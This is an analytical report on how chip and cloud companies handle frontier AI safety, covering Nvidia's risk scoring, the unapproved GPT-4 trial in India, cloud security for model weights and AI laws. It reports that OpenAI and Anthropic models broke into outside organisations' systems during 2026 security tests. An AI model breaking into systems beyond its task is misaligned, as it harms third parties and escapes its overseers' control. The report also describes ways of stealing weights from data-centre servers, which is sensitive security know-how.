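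Ordinary safeguards cannot lower a model's level. The software that lets a self-driving car see, for example, stays at level 3 even if it works perfectly. But Nvidia can bring a model down from level 5 to level 4 by testing it for a well-defined set of conditions and preventing its use outside them by technical means. Approval then passes from the committee to the head of the business unit, who presumably has an interest in selling the product. Nvidia could plausibly enforce such a restriction on a service it runs itself, but doing so on open models would be much harder because users can alter them. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to limit the risks of a model offered for download.

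The detailed assessment required at levels 4 and 5 scores each hazard, meaning each way the product could do harm, from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other inputs is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arrive faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The maximum is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, and the minimum is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

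Nvidia's template includes an example of a model that could spread disinformation, which scores 49 at first and 5 after three safeguards. No combination of the permitted values gives 49. The closest is 48, for a hazard that is highly probable (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), hidden (2) and random (2), since 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. If a filter on users' requests cuts the frequency to 1, the score falls to 12. If limits on the number of requests also slow the onset to 1, and invisible watermarks cut the detectability value to 0.5, the score is 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5, as in the template. Most of the reduction therefore depends on the engineers' belief that the filter makes a frequent problem very rare.

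The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would harm. Nvidia measures "severity" only by how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. A hazard with a very low probability can't score above 16, even if it is a biological attack that would kill millions. A recommendation system with an intermittent bias could also score 16 if the bias is highly probable (4) and rates 1 on everything else: 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1). Simkin and colleagues say that the exact numbers matter less than the comparison between risks, but comparing risks is what the formula does worst. They partly make up for this by promising that the company will test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios in addition to the scoring.

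Nvidia's risk scores have no cutoff above which it must not release a model. Engineers use the scores to help choose safeguards, and whoever approves the release decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Nvidia also defines a frontier model narrowly, as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and states that it is not developing any. An Nvidia model that equalled OpenAI's best would fall outside this definition, although it could do as much harm. It could still reach level 5 through its undefined capabilities. But some of Nvidia's strongest promises, such as initially giving only essential staff access to the weights, apply only to models that show frontier capabilities before release.

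The testing seems more substantial than the scoring. Nvidia runs Garak, a free tool that tries many known attacks on a model, and gives it top priority among its pre-release checks. Outside volunteers contribute new attacks, and anyone can check some of Nvidia's claims by running the tool on its open models. However, Simkin and colleagues concede that few public tests directly measure frontier risks. Nvidia would have to adapt some of the tests they propose, for example by turning a test of ordinary programming into one for malicious code.

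In 2026 Nvidia began recruiting a new AI safety and security team. It advertised for a distinguished engineer as "founding technical leader", a senior manager, a security researcher and an engineer to run evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team*, which drew on a Business Insider report. The new hires are to vet AI agents (models that carry out tasks independently) before deployment and build tools that repair software flaws. The title "founding technical leader" suggests that Nvidia had no such team when it published its framework, though other staff were evidently doing safety tests.

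The advertisements fit Nvidia's business interests. Companies that trust open models will use more of them, and they need chips to run them. A company can fund good safety work for commercial reasons, but this motive means the team's interests are most likely to conflict with Nvidia's over a model that is both popular and dangerous. It is unclear from the advertisements whether the team could stop a release. Nvidia did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

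### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, scored twelve of the frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. It published all 780 scores, one for each company and criterion, with quotations and reasons so that others could check its work.

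Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Microsoft and Amazon both got the median score of 18%, and Nvidia got 16%. The Canadian developer Cohere got the lowest score, 8%.

Nvidia's two-point deficit against Microsoft and Amazon means little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, full marks on one would be worth about 1.5 points, so slightly more generous marking on a few criteria could close the gap. The 16-point gap between Anthropic and the two cloud companies is harder to attribute to marking, because it equals full marks on about ten criteria.

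All the companies score poorly on this scale partly because the standard is so demanding. Nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their methods, while most AI companies had been writing frameworks for a year or two. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This comparison is fairer because every commitment it includes had already been made by at least one of the companies.

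Some of the largest gaps concern who can challenge a decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many also used phrases like "may consider" when describing serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment. This is becoming a more practical problem because laws in the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks.

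The study measures written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, so it may have a stake in the results. The comparison with Anthropic also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and several later revisions that METR's *Published company policies* lists.

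The scores suggest that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have published less that outsiders could hold them to than Anthropic and OpenAI have. They can't establish that Amazon's Nova models are more dangerous than Claude, or that Nvidia tests less carefully than Anthropic, and a less capable model may reasonably need fewer precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the best-known index that looks beyond the documents to wider safety practice, places Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of a group that includes xAI, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. It does not rate Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, which is reasonable for an index of leading model developers but leaves out three of the largest suppliers of AI computing.

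### The safety board and the test in India

The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI is a rare case where a provider's description of a safety check can be compared with its reported conduct. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own products, and the board was supposed to review new models for serious risks before either company released them.

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. It said the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". They had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. Staff documented the risks in detail and how they had tested for them, including tests by third parties where appropriate. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models,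 including OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Microsoft then ran its own separate safety review.

On paper, this arrangement is stronger than any of the four frameworks because a second company takes part in the decision. According to several accounts, however, Microsoft had already bypassed it in late 2022, when it tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without the board's approval.

The accusation became widely known in June 2024 through Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He told the New York Times, in an article republished by The New Zealand Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft lacked the board's approval for the test, and that the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system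 more widely. His account was partly second-hand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This differs slightly from the company's 2023 statement that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4 and that its procedures dated from 2021. Both accounts could be true if the procedures predated the board's final form. OpenAI's spokeswoman did not address the tests and said the company was proud of its safety record.

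Microsoft had been slow to discuss the Indian trial from the start. In February 2023 Semafor criticised the company for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot there. Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* that Microsoft then confirmed the trial to Futurism and described the chatbot as a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing more than a year before. That description could be accurate but incomplete, because a chatbot can run on one model in its first trials and on another later.

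Keach Hagey's later book on OpenAI, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, records that Altman, the company's chief executive, did not tell its directors about the test. He had also told them that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without users' knowledge, without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. It cites an April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

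Madhyamam reports that after the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, the company's 2024 denial was false, though it may have come from a misinformed spokesman. The confirmation deserves some caution because it rests on one newspaper's summary.

A month later the test came up at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Musk's lawyers called her to support his case, but she testified under oath, and her account agrees with the others. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley said of Altman in a recorded deposition that the directors "had real doubts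 that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

These accounts are good evidence that the test happened without the board's approval. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew beforehand. Someone there must have known of the plan in order to advise against it, yet Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. None of the accounts identifies anyone the test seriously harmed, apart from users who had strange conversations with Bing.

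The board's weakness was enforcement. Microsoft had the model, the machines to run it and a search engine with users in India, so it could start the test without OpenAI's help. The board could object only if it knew about the test, and it found out from complaints. Even then, neither company is known to have faced any consequence. The Indian users could not object either, because they did not know which model they were talking to. Microsoft reportedly confirmed it more than three years later.

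### Who reported the incidents of 2026

The India case raises the question of whether companies report their own failures. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, and the two companies' incidents became known in different ways.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia has agreed to buy. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI published a full account on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

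Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, the first in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that it had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. Anthropic did better than OpenAI at telling the public before someone else did, but at least three months passed between the first break-in and the announcement. OpenAI was slower to discover its part in the attack, but it then let outside researchers investigate, so readers don't have to rely only on the company's account.

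The infrastructure providers' frameworks would do little to speed up such reports. Amazon has procedures for fixing problems and shares information on threats with other developers, and Nvidia proposes to notify other developers of severe risks through its security bulletin. Neither company commits to telling the public about an incident within a fixed time. Amazon applies its thresholds mainly when deciding whether to release a model, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Its security measures for frontier models are meant to keep intruders away from the weights, while a test like OpenAI's needs measures to keep the model from getting out.

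## Who checks the security of data centres that hold other companies' models

Many of the servers that hold Anthropic's model weights belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services all offer its main models, according to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic can set strict rules for its own employees, but it can't hire, watch or dismiss the technicians who repair those servers.

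### Three ways in

A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted on a disk or while they travel over a network. But to run the model, an ordinary server has to decrypt them in memory, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the weights.

A provider's staff could access a server's memory by opening the server and attaching a device. An engineer with a powerful administration account might do it remotely, for example by moving the customer's program to a different machine. The least visible route is through firmware, the built-in software that starts a server and controls its parts. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so a malicious update could weaken the machine's protections without the customer's software detecting it.

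Anthropic relies partly on the size of its model weights, which run to several terabytes, to slow theft, and it limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Sending out two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second but about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. The limit does not stop someone from copying the weights on site and carrying them out of the building.

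Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and it rejects requests from outside approved networks. Most of its published controls govern its own accounts and devices. But the six kinds of attack it plans for include physical attacks and break-ins to cloud systems, and it withheld some details for public safety, so it may have undisclosed protections against a provider's staff.

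### Who secures what

Cloud providers and their customers divide security duties under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider normally secures the building, the hardware and the software that splits machines among customers. It takes on more security duties when it runs a finished model itself.

| Layer | Developer rents machines | Provider runs the model in its catalogue | What the developer can check |
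|---|---|---|---|
| Building and staff | Provider | Provider | Certificates and audit reports |
| Hardware and firmware | Provider | Provider | The same, plus signed reports from the chip where available |
| Operating system | Usually the developer | Provider | Its own settings, if it rents the machines |
| Permission to use the weights | Developer sets it, provider's systems enforce it | Contract between the two | Logs, some of which come from the provider |

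This arrangement defines what each side must protect, but it doesn't provide the developer with an inspector for the provider's half. The developer has to trust that the provider vets its technicians, that its access logs are complete, and that a given server is where the provider claims. Even cameras would not entirely solve this, since the developer would need to know they were pointed at the right machines.

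### Anthropic's promise and the word "insider"

A dispute over Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much a developer can leave unclear about its cloud provider. The policy required the ASL-3 safeguards for models that might significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic first released a model under these safeguards, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

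In version 2.2 of the policy, effective from 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including corporate espionage teams, terrorists, criminal hackers and "internal employees". It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

The new version also changed a footnote attached to "internal employees". Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning any insider who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision. It reasoned that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than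 a theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that risk.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and are large companies that might have corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in so many of their cloud regions that he concluded its weights must be stored in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He regarded these people as outsiders against whom Anthropic had promised to defend itself, because they don't work for Anthropic.

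Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further training until it found an adequate temporary fix. If no such fix existed, it had to delete the weights.

Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider a theft worth attempting within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak found even this far-fetched, because the theft would be a serious crime that could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company.

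Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share value depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), so the theft would pay, on average, if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. Habryka's numbers are invented, and Hodak's objection about prison still applies, because executives would face that punishment personally. The example mainly shows that the temptation to steal a model grows as more of a cloud company's value comes to depend on AI.

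### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

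Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the same view. He understood "insider" roughly as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does, to include non-employees with authorised access. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves was enough to address that risk.

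Habryka objected that this reading would expand an exemption from perhaps 50 to 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data-centre technician may well have without authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but was still not sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote differently.

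| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | An Amazon technician with no permission to use the weights | What follows for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff with access to the machines | Outsider | It must guard against an espionage team that uses him |
| Anyone with access to the machines | Excluded insider | It has promised nothing about him |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Not a sophisticated insider | It must guard against him, so compliance depends on whether he could steal them |

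Habryka has the better argument about the text. The footnote depends on the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the change by saying that only a small number of "employees" could steal a model. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even on a partner's premises. That requirement would mean little if the standard excluded the partner's whole technical staff.

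This does not prove a breach, because under his reading Anthropic broke the policy only if a provider's team could have taken the weights. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult for people without authorised access, though he was not confident. Nobody has published a test that would settle whether a team could have done it.

The exclusion could also weaken protection against attackers Anthropic did promise to stop. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that criminal hackers typically take over an insider's account. If Anthropic doesn't defend against insiders, it may have trouble defending against those who impersonate them.

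### What the 2026 versions changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, arguing that one company could not achieve the strictest measures by itself.

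Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer lists the attackers those protections must stop or defines "insider". Anthropic moved that detail to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

In the February report, it still claimed protection against corporate espionage and still excluded sophisticated insiders, with nearly the same definition. To justify the exclusion, it had argued in 2025 that the danger did not warrant protection against them, but in 2026 it wrote that such protection needed investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording, but neither the February report nor the July policy makes clear whether a cloud company's staff are insiders.

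The claim that Anthropic broke version 2.2 matters less now that version 3 governs all its models. The underlying disagreement still matters because Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to report changes. Outsiders can therefore hold it to its claim about corporate espionage, if they can work out what the claim means. Anthropic may have changed the February wording since then. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI's growing skill at cyberattacks influenced much of the August report, including its appendix on weight security.

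Anthropic also plans to let outside reviewers examine its Risk Reports, but for now it must do so only in certain cases, such as when a highly capable model is involved and Anthropic has withheld important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the trust had not done so. These reviewers would check Anthropic's account of its security rather than inspect Amazon's servers.

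### What a certificate proves

Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certificates. Careful business customers usually require these, and the large cloud companies routinely meet the requirements.

For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, one of the most common security audit reports, an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. If the company requires two people to approve access to a server room, for example, the auditor can check a sample of visits for two approvals. For an ISO 27001 certificate, an auditor examines how the company identifies and manages security risks. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI systems.

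These audits can uncover missed software patches, former employees whose passes still work and missing records. They are poor evidence about Habryka's scenario because none requires a company to withstand a well-funded team backed by the company's own executives. The audited company usually also pays the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers. Government approvals, such as the one for Microsoft's government cloud, provide further evidence but serve the government's own needs as a customer.

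The closest thing to a standard for securing frontier weights is a scale from the American research institute RAND. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5, which RAND called "currently not possible", covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts, but does not promise to reach that level alone.

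RAND's scale is useful because it specifies the type of attacker to defend against, but it is research guidance, so a developer can't ask Amazon to be certified against it. The cloud companies' frontier safety frameworks don't provide that assurance either. METR lists weight security as a common element of the policies it compares, but Amazon's framework covers only the models that Amazon develops.

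Anthropic's recommendations also include the idea that developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights if they all came under a credible industry-wide safety regime. Google and Amazon host Anthropic's models and also develop their own, so Anthropic could then guard less against them. That would be reasonable only if someone reliable was inspecting both companies.

### Confidential computing

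A technical alternative is to build the machine so that its owner can't read what runs on it. Confidential computing, which could let customers prove facts to a provider, can also protect them from the provider:

1. The processor reserves an isolated area for the developer's program and blocks the provider's own software from reading it.
2. It encrypts data before sending it to memory outside the protected hardware, so that someone who taps the connection gets only scrambled data.
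3. When the program starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If both are correct, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

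If one of the provider's administrators installs an altered program, the fingerprint changes and the developer withholds the key. The developer can therefore verify that the chip is genuine and is running the approved software. The check does not show who has physical access to the server, and it would not detect a mistake in the approved software.

Amazon already uses a related design, called Nitro, to keep its own staff out of customers' data. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that even Amazon's most senior administrators have no way in, and that the security consultancy NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is a good answer to the idea that an executive could log in. Habryka replied that hardware has a long history of failing against people who can take it apart. He also pointed to Anthropic's paper on confidential computing, which recommends measures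 that he said most data centres had not yet adopted.

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the developer has to trust its manufacturer, which writes the firmware and controls the signing keys. Anyone who stole those keys could make a compromised machine look genuine. With an Nvidia chip in an Amazon data centre, at least two companies would have to fail or collude for the protection to break down. But Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google. When it runs Claude on Amazon's chips in Amazon's data centre, Amazon vouches for the hardware and is also the company Anthropic wants protection from.

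### What a developer could demand

A developer could write stronger checks into its contract than a certificate provides, such as separate locked rooms, immediate notice of any unexplained access, and the right to send its own inspectors without warning. The most informative check would be a trial theft, in which a team chosen by the developer gets physical access to a working server holding dummy weights and tries to extract them. This would test the point on which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed.

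Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is not public whether Amazon or Google has accepted anything beyond the usual terms. A provider has good reasons to resist inspections, since other customers share its buildings and every inspector is another person with access.

Anthropic has some leverage over its cloud providers because it is a very large customer and can move some work between them, which a smaller developer could not do. But leaving over security would be expensive because Anthropic would still owe Amazon its minimum payments, and Amazon is also a large shareholder. Using several providers gives Anthropic more leverage over each of them, but it also puts copies of the model weights in more buildings, within reach of more people Anthropic did not hire.

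## Which AI rules cover cloud and chip companies

A legislature could require every cloud company to provide the better security that a developer can try to get from its own provider by contract. None of the main AI laws is known to do this. They place duties on the company that trains a model or markets it as its own. This definition leaves out companies that only supply chips, rent out servers or provide funding, although no clause exempts cloud companies by name.

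### Who has to comply

| Law | Who must comply | Training compute | Revenue | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it in the EU under its own name | About 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for stricter ones | No minimum | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above 10²⁵ also risk testing, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
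| California, SB 53 | A company that has trained or begun training a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, filings with a state office | 1 January 2027 |
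| Illinois, SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Safety audits | Unconfirmed |

The AI Act calls the regulated company a "provider", which here does not refer to cloud services. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must test it for severe dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

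California and New York set their threshold ten times higher. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits and notes that California has separately created a process for validating AI auditors.

The cloud customer in the earlier example, who rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, would just pass 10²⁶ operations and become a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The law would require nothing of the company that owns the chips, even though it performed every operation in its own data center. The revenue test exempts none of the six infrastructure providers considered here, since even CoreWeave takes in far more than $500 million a year. Their coverage depends only on whether they train large models themselves.

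### Supplying, hosting and financing

The AI Act requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to adequately protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", including data centres, against cyberattack. The developer bears this duty even when another company owns the data centre. When Anthropic runs Claude in an Amazon building, Anthropic must satisfy the Commission that the building is adequately protected, and it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

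This gives developers a reason to demand better security from their cloud companies, so the law may indirectly improve Amazon's security. That will work best for developers large enough to bargain, such as Anthropic.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft by insiders and outsiders, wherever the weights are stored. If someone steals weights from a cloud company's server, SB 53 does not require the cloud company to tell the state, and the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is stricter about reporting, since developers that sign it agree to report a theft of weights within five days.

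Hosting a finished model doesn't usually trigger these duties either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository is responsible for that model. Hugging Face is such a repository, so buying the company would not make Nvidia responsible under these rules for the models hosted there. The AI Act's duties for distributors apply to finished AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and not to the general-purpose models inside them.

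A host can become responsible for a model by changing it substantially, which the guidelines define as using at least roughly a third of the computing that trained the original. Microsoft altered DeepSeek's R1 to avoid harmful answers before offering it to customers, but this kind of training normally takes far less computing than that. A cloud company that builds its own product on another company's model is responsible for the product. Microsoft must therefore ensure that its Copilot assistant tells people they are dealing with a machine, while OpenAI remains responsible for the underlying model's risks.

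Under SB 53, an investment in an AI developer matters only if it amounts to control. When California decides whether a developer is large, it adds the developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic in shares that generally carry no votes, so it is unlikely to count as an affiliate. Even if it did, its revenue would be added to Anthropic's, but Amazon would not take on Anthropic's duties.

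An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered anyone operating a computing cluster above a certain size. Before selling a customer enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it planned to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. When legislators wrote SB 53, which he signed a year later, they chose to leave out cloud companies even though they already had a draft that included them.

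### The six companies

Infrastructure providers rarely publish how much computing they use to train their own models, but outsiders can sometimes work it out. For a language model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, a model with 340 billion parameters that it trained on 9 trillion tokens:

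6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That amount of computing is above the EU threshold for systemic risk, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models of that age into compliance. Nvidia would have to use about five and a half times as much to reach the threshold in California and New York, and it is not known whether a later Nemotron model has done so. Nvidia says in its framework that it is not developing frontier models, but this does not affect whether it meets the state threshold, which is based on the number of operations. Nvidia's statement is based on a comparison with the best models available.

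Microsoft announced in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would have passed 10²⁵ operations in 19 days and 10²⁶ in a little over six months. The model is therefore likely to be above the EU threshold and probably below the American one. Microsoft has since had more than a year to train larger models.

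Google and Amazon don't disclose how much computation they used to train their Gemini and Nova models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the first Gemini Ultra, from 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Google has trained several generations since then, so it has very probably passed 10²⁶.

| Company | Over-threshold model of its own | EU code of practice signed | US state duties | White House accord signed |
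|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes for the EU; unknown for the states | Not on the first list, August 2025 | Unknown | Yes |
| Amazon | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Microsoft | Probably for the EU; unknown for the states | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Google | Very probably for both | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Oracle | None known | Not on the first list | None known | No |
| CoreWeave | None known | Not on the first list | None known | No |

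The column on US state duties covers only California and New York because the scope of the Illinois law is unconfirmed. Where an entry is "unknown", the company knows the answer and the state may too, but the company's customers and neighbours can't easily find out.

Oracle and CoreWeave have the fewest duties in the table, though model weights stolen from their data centres might be as valuable as any at Google. Google has the most duties, but nearly all of them apply because it develops Gemini, so it would lose them if it sold its AI laboratory and kept its cloud business.

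### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had just adopted for AI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

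The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
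3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that no agency supervises it and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The text doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

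Even so, the accord is a change of policy. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best able to carry out such audits, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but he attended the lunch where the executives signed the accord.

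So were Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Lisa Su, head of the chip company AMD. None of them signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This is hard to interpret without knowing their reasons. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and sell access to other companies' models, so the accord's wording plainly fits them.

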